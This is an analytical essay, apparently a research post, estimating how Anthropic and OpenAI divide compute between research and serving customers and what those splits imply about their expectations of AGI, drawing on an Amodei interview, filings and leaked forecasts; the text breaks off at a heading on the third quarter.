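In *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026), Patel asked Amodei why he was not buying far more compute. Amodei had a "hunch" that what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center" was one or two years away, but he had described his company's purchases as more responsible than its competitors'. Patel thought this caution suited someone who expected AGI later.

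Amodei replied that he was fairly sure about the technology but much less sure about the revenue. He said that after such a system exists, trillions of dollars in revenue might take another one or two years, or possibly even five. Companies first have to adopt the system, and a new drug still needs clinical trials and factories. But an AI company has to reserve data centres a year or two ahead.

He illustrated the risk of buying too much compute with Anthropic's annualised revenue, which was about $10 billion at the start of 2026 after growing tenfold each year. If that growth continued, revenue would reach $1 trillion by the end of 2027, and the company could order $1 trillion a year of compute to match. But if revenue then turned out to be $800 billion, he said, nothing could save the company from bankruptcy. If revenue grew fivefold a year, it would reach only $250 billion, a quarter of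 the compute bill. He therefore buys enough compute to support hundreds of billions in revenue and accepts that he may have to turn customers away. Fortune (2026) summarised his position as a fear that even a slight miscalculation could sink the company.

This explains why a company might buy less compute than its forecasts seem to justify, but not why it would give customers a large share of that compute. A manager who was sure AGI was coming soon but didn't know how much revenue to expect could buy a moderate number of chips and give most of them to research.

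A company that bets heavily on AGI by signing long contracts for compute may have to serve more customers later to pay for them. Reuters reported that about 80% of the $518 billion in commitments in Anthropic's draft prospectus either cannot be cancelled or must be paid whether or not it uses the capacity. According to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026), Anthropic needs annual revenue in the hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup its commitments. For a company that made such a bet, using a large share of its compute to serve customers would partly be a result of expecting AGI.

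Amodei said that if companies put all their compute into training, they would have no revenue and couldn't raise money, sign compute deals or buy more chips the next year. If they put it all into serving customers, their models would fall behind and customers would leave. His illustrative figure of 50% lies between these extremes. He added that companies can be profitable as long as research's share of compute is smaller than their gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving.

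Suppose a company spends a share r of its compute budget on research and the rest on serving customers, at a gross margin of m. Each dollar of compute then brings in (1 − r)/(1 − m) dollars of revenue, which covers the whole dollar when r is no larger than m. In Amodei's example, revenue is three times the cost of serving, so the margin is two thirds. Such a company could raise research from 50% to 67% of its compute and still cover its whole compute bill from revenue, leaving aside salaries and other costs. Above 67%, investors would have to pay for some of the research. A research share above the margin is therefore better evidence of expectations about AGI than one below it, although those expectations may be the investors' as much as the managers'.

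Anthropic had told investors that it planned to be profitable from 2028. Patel asked whether that wouldn't be the best time to reinvest everything, since the geniuses might arrive just then. Amodei answered that companies in this industry don't really choose whether to make a profit. They order compute in advance, so they profit when they have underestimated demand and lose money when they have overestimated it and have compute left over for research.

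Anthropic's later results fit Amodei's account only loosely. In the second quarter it made an operating profit while demand exceeded its compute, as the account predicts. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that growth then slowed and the company returned to an operating loss. That suggests Anthropic overestimated demand, but *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) attributes the loss to expensive short-term compute, which a company needs when it has ordered too little in advance. *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (CNN Chile, 2026) adds that $2 billion of the quarter's costs were non-cash charges for a donation programme. Without those charges Anthropic would have made a profit of about $1.4 billion, so its losses are a poor guide to how much compute its researchers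 had.

Patel also doubted that AGI would need willing customers. If a bank or a drug company didn't want to use the geniuses, he said, the geniuses could start their own companies or work on improving AI. Amodei asked whether $1 trillion a year of compute would bring much more than $300 billion. "If your competitor is buying a trillion, yes there is," Patel replied. If returns to compute are logarithmic, the larger sum adds about 1.7 doublings, which may not justify risking bankruptcy. But in a race against a rival spending $1 trillion, a company spending $300 billion has less than a third of the rival's compute. Amodei conceded "some gain" but repeated that a company whose forecast was off by a year would destroy itself.

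Amodei had a better answer about the industry as a whole. He roughly estimated that it is building 10 to 15 gigawatts of capacity in 2026 and tripling that each year, which would give about 300 gigawatts in 2029. At $10 billion to $15 billion per gigawatt per year, that would cost $3 trillion to $4.5 trillion a year, roughly what Patel thought someone expecting AGI should want. Patel then suggested that Anthropic might be spending $100 billion a year by 2027 or 2028, and Amodei said the numbers were too small. The commitments Anthropic has since disclosed through the end of 2030 total about $447.5 billion, or about $105 billion a year on average. That is close to Patel's guess, though Anthropic will probably sign more contracts.

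Patel concluded that Amodei's outlook seemed compatible with trillions of dollars of value being ten years away. Amodei disagreed, saying he found it hard to imagine that AI revenue would not reach trillions before 2030. But Patel's point holds for an outsider who sees only the purchases, because a cautious company that expects AGI soon could order as many chips as a confident company that expects it later. Uncertainty about revenue therefore means that the size of a company's orders reveals little about when it expects AGI. Diminishing returns make the way a company divides its compute less informative, but still useful, because a company that expects AGI soon should still choose a somewhat higher research share.

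### What customers provide besides profit

Customers also show a company what its models do badly. Amodei told Patel that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, began as an attempt to speed up the company's own research. Early in 2025 he encouraged employees to try using the models for this. The tool spread quickly among them, and the company decided to sell it. Millions of outside users now send feedback too, but he said fast feedback from employees mattered more in the early days.

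Customers can contribute to research, but a company can get some of the same benefit from its own staff. Ten million users are also unlikely to reveal many faults that the first million missed. The need for feedback could justify serving some customers, but hardly using a third of a company's compute to do it. It therefore only slightly weakens the evidence that a company giving customers that much compute doesn't expect AGI soon.

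OpenAI's Altman has given a different reason for serving the public, which is that releasing systems early and often lets society adapt and tell companies what it wants. He calls this iterative deployment, and Fortune (2024) quotes him warning against building "AGI in a basement". Someone who holds this view would serve the public whether AGI was two years away or twenty, so we can infer little about OpenAI's timelines from the mere fact that it has customers. But the view doesn't determine how much compute customers should get. When the article appeared, OpenAI had not yet released its video generator Sora, partly because it was so expensive.

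Customers may matter most because they help persuade investors to fund the company. Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion by the end of September 2026, about 20 times as much as Safe Superintelligence, which had released no product. Anthropic is older and larger, so revenue can't explain the whole difference, but investors would be unlikely to put that much into a company with nothing to sell. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) then offered about 801 million new shares at an expected $70 to $78 each, which would raise $56 billion to $63 billion before fees, more than three times the company's revenue for the first half of the year.

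The blogger Zvi points out in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that Anthropic still had about $131 billion on hand by June. If so little of the investors' money had been spent, the profit from one more customer was probably not what limited research. The company needed customers to provide a record of growth that would persuade investors and chip suppliers to commit even more. Zvi reads the prospectus as a plan for "closing the loop", or using AI systems to improve AI systems, and says that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this. A company with such a plan can still need strong sales figures to raise the money for it.

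A company that depends on outside money may need to serve customers to fund its research, so giving them a large share of its compute is weak evidence that it expects AGI to be far off. A company like Google or Meta can pay for research out of advertising revenue, so the same share would be stronger evidence in its case.

A company that turns customers away may also lose them to competitors. *7 figures to figure out Anthropic's business* (Muppidi and Hirsch, 2026) reports that many of Anthropic's customers can reduce or cancel their spending at any time, and that five customers provided about 25% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. A few months of poor service could therefore do lasting damage.

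In a race, taking compute from customers would also help a rival. Suppose the customers in the earlier example move to a competitor, which spends the profit on 40 units of research compute. The first company has gained 10 units now, lost 40 later, and given its rival 40. If it counts a rival's gain as equal to a loss of its own, serving is worth 80p instead of 40p. It should then take compute from customers only if it is at least 87.5% sure that AGI will arrive within 15 months. The rival would gain less if it had no spare chips, because it would have to drop some of its own customers to take the new ones.

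The case for keeping customers depends on the number of competitors. Big Technology's *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell* (2026) suggests there may now be five, six or seven companies at the frontier instead of one or two. With that many, a customer who can't get one company's best model has several good alternatives. But competition also lowers prices, so each customer is worth less and the case for keeping them is weaker.

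Competition can make serving customers a sign that a company expects AGI soon. Such a company, if it loses a customer to a competitor, has to worry about what the competitor will do with the profit as well as about losing it. It may therefore keep customers that an ordinary business would let go.

### Chips that can't easily change jobs

Some compute goes to customers because it isn't much use for anything else. Older or scattered chips, for example, may not be usable in a large training run.

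These limits are less strict than they seem, because much of R&D is itself inference and a company could often use its old chips for that.

Where limits on moving compute to research do apply, they can hide a company's strong belief that AGI is near. If 25 of a company's 100 units of compute were useful only for serving customers, the company could give the other 75 to research and still report an R&D share of only 75%. An observer might take this for a moderate preference for research, even though the managers had given it all the compute they could.

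Demand also changes with the time of day. *AWS' mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic's Claude* (Albergotti, October 2025) described how Anthropic used Project Rainier, a group of Amazon data centres in three states with a million of Amazon's own chips. Most of the chips were running inference. Anthropic used some of them for training in the evening and paused those runs during the day, when inference work increased.

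Research can use the compute that customers leave idle at night, which raises the R&D share without anyone deciding to favour research. Suppose that customers need 60 of a company's 100 units for 14 hours a day and 30 units for the other 10 hours, an average of 47.5 units. If research uses the rest, it gets 40% of the compute by day but 52.5% over the whole day. The extra compute at night costs the company almost no revenue, so it is almost no evidence of when the company expects AGI. Taking chips from paying customers at noon would be much stronger evidence.

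Contracts with customers can limit managers in a similar way. If a company has promised a business a certain speed or capacity, it can't move the chips needed to provide it to research without breaking the agreement. Muppidi and Hirsch found that many of Anthropic's customers have no long-term commitment, but Anthropic may still be obliged to serve them. The prospectus coverage includes little about what Anthropic owes its customers, so it is hard to judge how much compute it has to reserve for them.

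Physical and contractual limits prevent managers from reassigning some compute, so only the division of the rest is evidence of when the company expects AGI. These limits probably matter a lot over a few weeks and much less over two or three years, because managers can order different chips and let contracts expire.

### Unsure managers and divided companies

Managers who think AGI is probably near may still serve customers in case they are wrong about the timing. Suppose (with invented numbers) that a company that puts everything into research has a 30% chance of building AGI first if it arrives next year, and a company with a balanced split has a 20% chance. If AGI takes five more years, the all-research company runs out of money and has no chance, while the balanced one still has 20%. The all-research strategy is better only if the probability that AGI arrives next year is above two thirds.

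Amodei told Patel that his guess of one to three years for AGI was "more like a 50/50 thing", while he was at least 90% confident that it would arrive within ten years. Someone with those views could sincerely say that AGI might be two years away and still run a company that would survive if it took eight. We should then expect a balanced split of compute from him.

Hedging against AGI arriving late weakens the link between how a company divides its compute and when it expects AGI, but doesn't remove it. As managers become more confident that AGI will arrive early, they have less reason to hedge and should gradually give research more compute. A company would have to be very confident of early AGI to abandon its customers, but keeping them rules out little more than certainty that AGI will arrive within the year.

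The managers may also disagree about when AGI will arrive. Suppose the head of research expects it in two years and wants 85% of the compute for research, while the head of sales expects it in twenty and thinks research should get 45%. If they settle on 65%, an outsider who treats the split as one person's decision might conclude that the company expects AGI sometime between those two dates, though neither manager does.

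Founders with firm control can reduce this problem. At Anthropic, a company that the co-founders own will hold 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, though a separate trust can elect most of the directors. Zvi expects the founders to run Anthropic indefinitely. Anthropic's division of compute therefore probably reflects the founders' expectations more closely than it would if ownership were widely dispersed, although the seven co-founders can also disagree with one another.

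Disagreement within a company makes its compute split weaker evidence of when it expects AGI, and makes a change in the split harder to interpret. If research's share rose from 65% to 80%, the head of sales might have changed her mind about AGI, or she might have been overruled.

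## How does OpenAI divide its compute?

OpenAI used about three quarters of its compute for R&D in 2024, but only 50% to 62% in 2025, because compute for customers grew faster than compute for research. Its forecasts from early 2026 imply that R&D's share would rise to about 70% in 2026 and 2027, then fall by 2030. These shares are all calculated from leaked documents, so they are less reliable than figures from a filing.

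| Year | R&D compute | Serving compute | R&D share | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $5 billion | $1.8 billion | 74% | Estimated from leaked documents |
| 2025 | $9 billion | $7.2–8.8 billion | 51–56% | R&D projected; serving estimated from leaks |
| 2025, payments to Microsoft only | $10.6 billion | $6.6 billion | 62% | Audited, then leaked; purpose partly inferred |
| 2026 | $32 billion | $14 billion | 69% | R&D projected (leaked); serving estimated |
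| 2027 | $65 billion | $27 billion | 70% | R&D projected (leaked); serving estimated |
| 2028 | $121 billion | $41 billion | 75% | R&D projected (leaked); serving estimated |
| 2029 | $111 billion | $62 billion | 64% | Both estimated from leaked projections |
| 2030 | $111 billion | $92 billion | 55% | Both estimated from leaked projections |

### The 2024 figures

The 2024 row starts from reports in The Information and The New York Times that OpenAI spent $3 billion on training compute and $1.8 billion on inference. Epoch AI added $2 billion for research, double the reported figure, and grouped it with training because nobody outside OpenAI knows how the company distinguishes the two.

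The doubling assumes that OpenAI spread research costs over two years, but R&D's share doesn't depend heavily on that assumption. The share would be 69% instead of 74% if OpenAI hadn't spread the costs at all, and 80% if it had spread them over four years.

OpenAI's audited accounts make the four-year case look unlikely. Zitron reports in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* that the accounts show a total R&D expense of $7.81 billion for 2024. American accounting rules normally require companies to book research costs as they incur them. Spreading the costs over four years would imply $7 billion of R&D compute, leaving only about $0.8 billion for researchers' pay and all other R&D expenses. Epoch AI's figure of $5 billion leaves a more believable $2.8 billion.

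### Customers catch up in 2025

Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) says OpenAI projected about $9 billion of R&D compute for 2025, again based on The Information's reporting. The audited R&D expense was $19.18 billion, but that includes staff as well as compute. The closest figure in the accounts is the $10.59 billion that OpenAI paid Microsoft for R&D. Zitron thinks this was most likely the cost of training models. If he is right, OpenAI spent at least 18% more on R&D compute than it had projected, and it may have rented more from other suppliers.

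Spending on serving customers grew much faster. Inference costs quadrupled in 2025, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast*, which summarises a report by The Information. That would take them from $1.8 billion to about $7.2 billion. OpenAI's adjusted gross margin of 33% on revenue of $13.1 billion suggests a higher figure of about $8.8 billion, though some of that may not be compute.

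Epoch AI concludes that R&D and inference each took roughly half of OpenAI's compute in 2025. It also says OpenAI's budget of about $50 billion for 2026 is roughly triple the 2025 total, which implies about $17 billion for 2025. The projected R&D figure and the two serving estimates add up to between $16 billion and $18 billion, which is fairly close to that total.

OpenAI's payments to Microsoft suggest a higher research share, 62%, if we count the $6.05 billion booked under cost of revenue and the $0.53 billion booked under sales and marketing as spending on serving customers. But these payments exclude any compute OpenAI bought from other providers. capefearadvisors calculates that Microsoft received about 81% of OpenAI's cost of revenue but only 55% of its R&D expense. We don't know how much of the rest of either was compute.

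Most of this change does not show up in the accounting categories. R&D's share of compute fell by 12 to 23 percentage points between 2024 and 2025, but R&D expense only went from 75% to 72% of R&D and cost of revenue combined. This is partly because R&D costs other than payments for compute seem to have roughly tripled. Cost of revenue also grew only 2.8-fold while inference costs quadrupled. OpenAI may have booked some of the cost of free users under sales and marketing, which grew fivefold.

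OpenAI's research compute roughly tripled in 2025, even though research's share of the total fell from about three quarters to half. Averaging Epoch AI's estimates for the start and end of each year gives OpenAI about 245,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 and 1.06 million in 2025. Research therefore had about 180,000 in 2024 and 530,000 in 2025, while customers took more than half of the new chips. A manager who expected AGI soon might have been content with that, but keeping research's share at 74% would have left 790,000 chips for research.

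### The forecasts to 2030

OpenAI's latest forecast with a reported split between research and serving dates from February 2026. According to The Decoder, the company expected to spend $665 billion on training and running models through 2030, including nearly $440 billion (66%) on training. It expected training to cost $32 billion in 2026 and around $65 billion in 2027. Digital Today, citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that OpenAI expected to spend $121 billion on research compute in 2028. Both reports say that OpenAI expected to spend $85 billion more than it took in in 2028, so they probably describe the same plan.

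No one has reported yearly figures for serving, but we can estimate them from revenue. OpenAI forecast revenue of $30 billion in 2026, $62 billion in 2027 and, according to CGTN (2026), more than $280 billion in 2030. It also forecast gross margins between 52% and 67%. We assume that the margin rises evenly across that range, that the revenue left after the margin pays for serving compute, and that serving costs grow at a steady rate between 2027 and 2030. Serving then costs $237 billion from 2026 to 2030. The reported totals leave $225 billion for serving, so our estimate is about 5% too high.

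On these figures, R&D's share peaks at about 75% in 2028, then falls to about 55% in 2030. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, so this pattern, taken alone, might suggest that the company is preparing for a decisive year.

The 2028 peak in R&D's share is less certain than the decline after it, because the peak depends on combining two press reports that may define research differently. Without the $121 billion figure, we know only that training costs for 2028 to 2030 total $343 billion. If annual costs rose at a steady rate from $65 billion in 2027, they would grow by about 31% a year, after doubling between 2026 and 2027. R&D's share would then fall from 70% in 2027 to 67% in 2028 and 61% in 2030, with no peak in 2028. Either way, under the plan, customers would get a larger share in 2030 than in 2027.

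In Dean's forecast, by contrast, R&D's share rises to 83% as AI systems take over the research. If OpenAI's planners expected something similar in 2028, it would be odd to slow the growth of the research budget then. Cheaper chips partly explain the slowdown, since a flat budget buys more computing each year. The planners may also have written a forecast that cautious investors would believe, whatever their own expectations were.

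OpenAI has since raised its totals. Quartz (2026) reported in July that projected compute spending through 2030 had risen to around $750 billion. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI projections point to a massive $278 billion cash burn through 2030* describes a company presentation from the same month that put compute and infrastructure at about $856 billion. Stan (2026) warns in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* that part of the increase since February may come from adding infrastructure to the category.

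The July presentation allows a rough estimate of the newer split. It forecasts $840 billion of revenue over the five years, almost the same as the $856 billion compute bill. When the two are equal, research's share of compute equals the gross margin, by the arithmetic of Amodei's example. If OpenAI still expected margins of 52% to 67%, research would get between 53% and 68% of the compute budget, probably towards the top of that range because most of the revenue comes in the later years, when margins are highest. So research's share doesn't seem to have grown with the much larger budget.

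OpenAI now expects revenue of about $105 billion and a cash burn of $40 billion in 2027, according to Dina (2026), in *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*. In February it expected revenue of $62 billion and a cash burn of $57 billion. At a gross margin of 56%, serving customers would take about $19 billion of the extra $43 billion in revenue, leaving $24 billion. OpenAI also plans to burn $17 billion less cash, which leaves only about $7 billion for research and everything else. Even if research got all of it, R&D's share in 2027 would be about 61% rather than 70%.

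This calculation assumes that OpenAI pays for compute in the year it uses it and that its margin forecast hasn't changed. If partners are paying for more of the data centres, research compute could grow without the increase appearing in the cash forecast. But the revision suggests that OpenAI now plans to give customers a larger share of its compute in the year before its automated-research target.

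None of these forecasts deserves much confidence. In early 2025, OpenAI expected to burn about $8 billion in 2026. It raised the figure to $17 billion later that year, to $25 billion in February 2026 and to $45 billion by December. Altman also spoke in 2025 of committing $1.4 trillion to computing, but the company later gave investors a target of about $600 billion. OpenAI risks little by making a forecast it can change every few months, so its forecasts are much weaker evidence of what it expects than the money it actually spent in 2024 and 2025.

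### Most research compute goes to experiments

OpenAI spent $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to final training runs. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) checked whether this was unusual by studying two smaller Chinese AI companies, MiniMax and Z.ai. Both disclosed their R&D compute spending as part of listing their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026.

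| Company | Period of spending | R&D compute | Share for final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

To calculate the last column, Denain and Wu matched each company's spending to the models it released about a quarter later, since a company pays for training months before a release. They then estimated the cost of each model's final training run. For most models, they divided the number of operations in the run by the number a chip performs in an hour, then multiplied the result by a rental price of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour.

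A training run of 30 trillion trillion operations would fall near the middle of Epoch AI's range for GPT-4o. An H100 can perform at most 989 trillion operations a second, but chips are idle much of the time while data is moved to them. At 25% of peak speed, the run would need about 34 million chip-hours, which would cost $67 million at $2 an hour. Neither the speed nor the price is known exactly, so Denain and Wu repeated the calculation 50,000 times with different plausible values.

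The results are uncertain. Estimates of the cost of training one MiniMax video model, Hailuo 02, range from $5 million to $51 million. Excluding the Hailuo models lowers MiniMax's share to about 12%, which is probably too low because the R&D total still includes the experiments for those models. For OpenAI, the main uncertainty is the cost of GPT-4.5, but even the top of Epoch AI's range, about $1.2 billion, would be only a quarter of the company's spending on R&D compute.

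The shares also measure spending. Experiments often leave chips idle while researchers fix errors or wait for the next run, so final runs probably account for a larger share of computing operations than of spending.

A company in a hurry to build AGI may still put most of its research compute into experiments, because they show which large model is worth training and produce better methods that may bring AGI sooner. OpenAI's 9.6% share for training runs therefore doesn't suggest a lack of urgency. That share might even fall at a company racing towards automated research, as in Dean's forecast.

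The size of a final training run can be a misleading guide to how much compute a company uses for R&D. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5, released about six months earlier. OpenAI's R&D compute was roughly doubling at the time. GPT-5 needed less training compute because of progress in post-training, the stage that follows a model's initial training on a huge body of text and includes reinforcement learning. In Epoch AI's illustration, a company that had spent $200 million on initial training and $2 million on post-training could now match the result by spending $20 million on initial training and the same $2 million on post-training. Developing the better post-training techniques took many experiments.

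A small share for final training runs isn't evidence of urgency either. MiniMax and Z.ai had less than a twentieth of OpenAI's R&D compute, and they also used most of theirs for other work. Since companies in such different positions made similar choices, the reason probably has more to do with how AI research works than with when they expect AGI.

### Belief in AGI or the cost of competing

OpenAI's total research spending is harder to dismiss as evidence of when it expects AGI. In 2024 it spent about $1.35 on R&D compute for every dollar of revenue, and in 2025 between 70 and 80 cents. Its managers may spend this much because they think AGI is near, because their models become outdated within months and customers leave for better ones, or both.

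The competitive explanation fits what Epoch AI says about GPT-5. OpenAI could have applied the new techniques to a larger model, but that would have taken more time and more compute for experiments. Anthropic's models had been beating OpenAI's at programming, and Epoch AI thinks this competition made OpenAI settle for a smaller model it could release sooner. A company worried about losing customers this year would make that choice, but a company racing to AGI might make it too, since a model that uses less compute leaves more for the next round of research.

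Copying makes research leads short-lived. Denain and Wu point out that if most R&D compute goes to finding out what works, a rival that learns what works can reproduce the result for a fraction of the cost. They cite Anthropic's disclosure that MiniMax extracted over 13 million exchanges from Claude, apparently to train its own models. A leading company therefore has to keep paying for new research to stay ahead.

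OpenAI's choice to lead rather than follow competitors doesn't require a belief in AGI, although such a belief would make the choice easier. Because copying is so cheap, an ordinary business might prefer to follow. OpenAI could have spent far less than $5 billion in 2024 and sold slightly worse models at lower prices. Heavy research makes commercial sense only if customers will pay much more for the best model than for one that is a few months behind. Anthropic's sales suggest that they will, since its newest models bring in most of its revenue.

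OpenAI's response to unexpected demand is better evidence that it valued research highly. In 2025, demand for ChatGPT and its other services exceeded the company's plans, and it bought expensive compute at short notice to serve customers, according to The Decoder. Its gross margin was 33% instead of the 46% it had aimed for, a difference of about $1.7 billion. OpenAI could have moved more chips from research to those customers, but R&D compute seems to have ended the year above its projection. Managers who thought AGI was close would probably protect research this way, but so would managers who were afraid of delaying their next product, so this is only weak evidence that OpenAI's managers thought AGI was close.

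OpenAI's pricing in 2026, however, suggests that its managers don't think research compute in the next two years will decide who reaches AGI first. Jin reports in *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion* that the company cut the prices of its latest models to win business customers from Anthropic while it was losing more than $10 billion a quarter. Lower prices attract more use and bring in less money for each chip. If managers thought research compute would be decisive, they could have kept prices high, served fewer customers and given the spare chips to researchers. They might still have cut prices to keep profits away from a rival, but competition for market share is the simpler explanation.

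OpenAI's research funding fits both explanations. In 2024 and 2025, its research share was well above its gross margin, so investors were paying for much of the research. For 2030, the February plan puts the research share at 55% to 61% and the margin at up to 67%, so customers would pay for all the compute and cash flow would be positive. Investors could support the plan without believing in AGI, because the forecast revenue comes mostly from familiar products: about $150 billion from consumers, $70 billion from business subscriptions and similar sales, $47.5 billion from developers who pay to use the models in their own software, and $15 billion from hardware and other new products.

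Ordinary competition therefore explains most of what OpenAI has done with its compute, including the shift towards customers in 2025, the price cuts and the slower growth of research spending after 2027. These choices are also consistent with a belief that AGI is a few years away, but little in the figures can be explained only by that belief. The figures fit less well with a belief that AGI is less than a year away, because a company that believed this would have little reason to buy expensive compute for customers or to plan for more customers in 2027.

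A shortage of money may soon force OpenAI to choose which uses of compute to protect. It is trying to raise $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to Dina, and has given investors more time to decide. *OpenAI烧钱速度失控？* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 金融界, reports that OpenAI originally sought $30 billion at a higher valuation. The company held more than $100 billion in cash at the end of September, so it could cover the $40 billion it plans to burn in 2027 without new money. If investors remain reluctant after that, though, it will have to cut something. 金融界 says the rising burn may force OpenAI to reconsider its priorities, and that hundreds of millions of people use ChatGPT without paying but still need compute. If OpenAI severely limited those users to protect its experiments, that would be stronger evidence that it expects AGI soon than anything in its forecasts.

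## How does Anthropic divide its compute?

Anthropic used at least 66% of its compute for R&D in the first half of 2026, up from at least 51% a year earlier. The company doesn't publish either percentage, so readers have to derive them from its accounts.

### From the accounts to a split

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure for all purposes. It reported a cost of revenue of $2.38 billion, equal to 27% of that spending. Paying customers may have accounted for less than 27%, since cost of revenue can include items other than compute, such as customer support.

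Tom's Hardware estimates that free access cost at most another $640 million. Subtracting both amounts from the total leaves at least $5.93 billion for training, research and Anthropic's internal use of Claude.

| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Whose figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1.16 billion | $16.29 billion | Anthropic |
| Compute for all uses | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion | Anthropic |
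| Cost of revenue | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion | Anthropic |
| Free access, at most | $0.12 billion | $0.64 billion | Tom's Hardware's estimate |
| R&D and internal use, at least | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion | Tom's Hardware's estimate |
| R&D share, at least | 51% | 66% | Calculated from the rows above |
| R&D share if free access used no compute | 56% | 73% | Calculated from the rows above |

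R&D's share therefore rose by 10 to 22 percentage points in a year. OpenAI's leaked forecast implies an R&D share of 69% for 2026, so Anthropic and OpenAI seem to have reached similar splits.

Anthropic paid for its research differently in the two periods, though. In the first half of 2025, it had only $0.14 billion of revenue left after serving costs, against at least $1.2 billion of R&D compute, so investors paid for nearly all of its research. A year later it had $13.9 billion left, more than twice the cost of its R&D compute. By Amodei's rule, a company needs outside money when research's share of compute is larger than the company's gross margin. Anthropic's research share was far above its 12% margin in 2025 and below its 85% margin in 2026. The 2025 share, though lower, is therefore better evidence of unusual expectations about AGI.

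### One pool of chips, ordered far ahead

Anthropic assigns its shared compute where it is most productive, according to CNN Chile (2026). UA.News' *Anthropic commits up to $567 billion for computing capacity* (2026) describes software that Anthropic developed to spread its work across chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD. Anthropic's managers therefore probably decide most of the split themselves.

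Anthropic orders compute 12 to 18 months ahead, so between mid-2024 and mid-2025 it must have ordered most of what it used in the first half of 2026. By mid-2025 its revenue was about $1.2 billion per half-year, and the compute it was ordering for the first half of 2026 would cost nearly eight times that.

Anthropic records these costs as the capacity becomes available, whether or not customers are using it yet, so its revenue per dollar of compute jumps when demand grows faster than it expected. The table below combines the quarterly figures in *Anthropic*, a profile by the investment-research firm Sacra, with the 2025 total of $7.33 billion in Observer's *Dario Amodei’s $518 Billion Bet Gives AI’s Infrastructure Leaders the Upper Hand* (2026). Some of the compute figures are calculated by subtracting one period's total from another's.

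| Period | Revenue | Compute | Revenue per dollar of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | $1.16 billion | $2.33 billion | $0.50 |
| Third quarter of 2025 | $1.38 billion | $2.05 billion | $0.67 |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | $2.04 billion | $2.95 billion | $0.69 |
| First quarter of 2026 | $4.73 billion | $3.39 billion | $1.40 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $11.56 billion | $5.56 billion | $2.08 |
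| Third quarter of 2026 | $16.96 billion | $9.86 billion | $1.72 |

The ratio tripled between the end of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, probably in large part because Anthropic got more customers than it had planned for. Engineers may also have made Claude cheaper to run, but a threefold improvement in half a year would be surprising.

Anthropic doesn't explain how it divides its pool of compute. It also doesn't disclose the share of each type of chip or its capacity in gigawatts, so outsiders can measure the split only in dollars. Leaked figures for OpenAI make it possible to separate final training runs from experiments, but Anthropic doesn't provide that breakdown.

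### Why customers' share fell

Paying customers' share of Anthropic's compute fell from at most 44% to at most 27% in a year. One might read this as a sign that Anthropic had come to care more about research, perhaps because it expected AGI sooner.

But Anthropic earned $1.14 in revenue for each dollar it spent on serving customers in the first half of 2025, and $6.84 a year later. At the 2025 rate, serving the customers of early 2026 would have cost $14.3 billion, 60% more than Anthropic's whole compute bill. Revenue per serving dollar may have risen because customers moved to more expensive models, each chip produced more tokens, or fewer serving chips sat idle. As a hypothetical example, if the average price of a token doubled and each dollar of compute produced three times as many tokens, revenue per serving dollar would rise sixfold.

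But greater efficiency doesn't by itself give managers a reason to move chips to research. If a token takes less compute to generate, a company with customers waiting can serve more of them with the same chips. In the logarithmic model used earlier, where each doubling of compute adds the same value, a sixfold gain in serving efficiency leaves the best split unchanged. Efficiency reduces the share of compute that goes to customers only if the company runs out of customers who will pay.

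Anthropic told investors that it had more demand than compute. If so, reducing paying customers' share of its compute cost it a lot of revenue. If Anthropic had kept that share at 44% in the first half of 2026, customers would have had another $1.54 billion of compute, which would have brought in $10.5 billion at the average rate. Even at half that rate, the extra revenue would have been $5.3 billion, about a third of the company's actual revenue. Managers who gave up that much revenue for research must have valued the research very highly.

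But not all unmet demand would have produced revenue. Subscribers pay a fixed monthly price for a usage allowance, and many who reach the limit would like more without paying more. Subscriptions brought in 21% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to Sacra. Some of the unmet demand may also have come only at busy times of day. And revenue grew by 144% between the first and second quarters, perhaps too fast for managers to rearrange research projects already under way.

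Amodei told Patel that demand largely determines how much compute companies have left for research, which fits poorly with the filing. If a company gave researchers only the compute its customers didn't use, customers should have to wait only at busy times. So Anthropic was probably reserving some compute for research, though nobody outside the company can say how much.

With free users included, Anthropic spent $1.05 on R&D compute for every dollar of serving compute in the first half of 2025, and $1.96 a year later. If managers chose both splits freely, the logarithmic model implies, as a rough estimate, that they came to value doubling R&D compute nearly twice as much, relative to doubling serving compute.

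Expecting AGI sooner could lead to a change of that size, but so could rapid growth. Research done in 2026 improves the models that Anthropic will sell in 2027, and a company whose revenue has just grown fourteenfold may expect a much larger market by then. Competition also favours research, because most of Anthropic's revenue comes from models less than about six months old. The shift towards research is therefore only weak evidence that Anthropic's managers expect AGI soon, since a fast-growing company with ordinary expectations might well have done the same.

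### The third quarter

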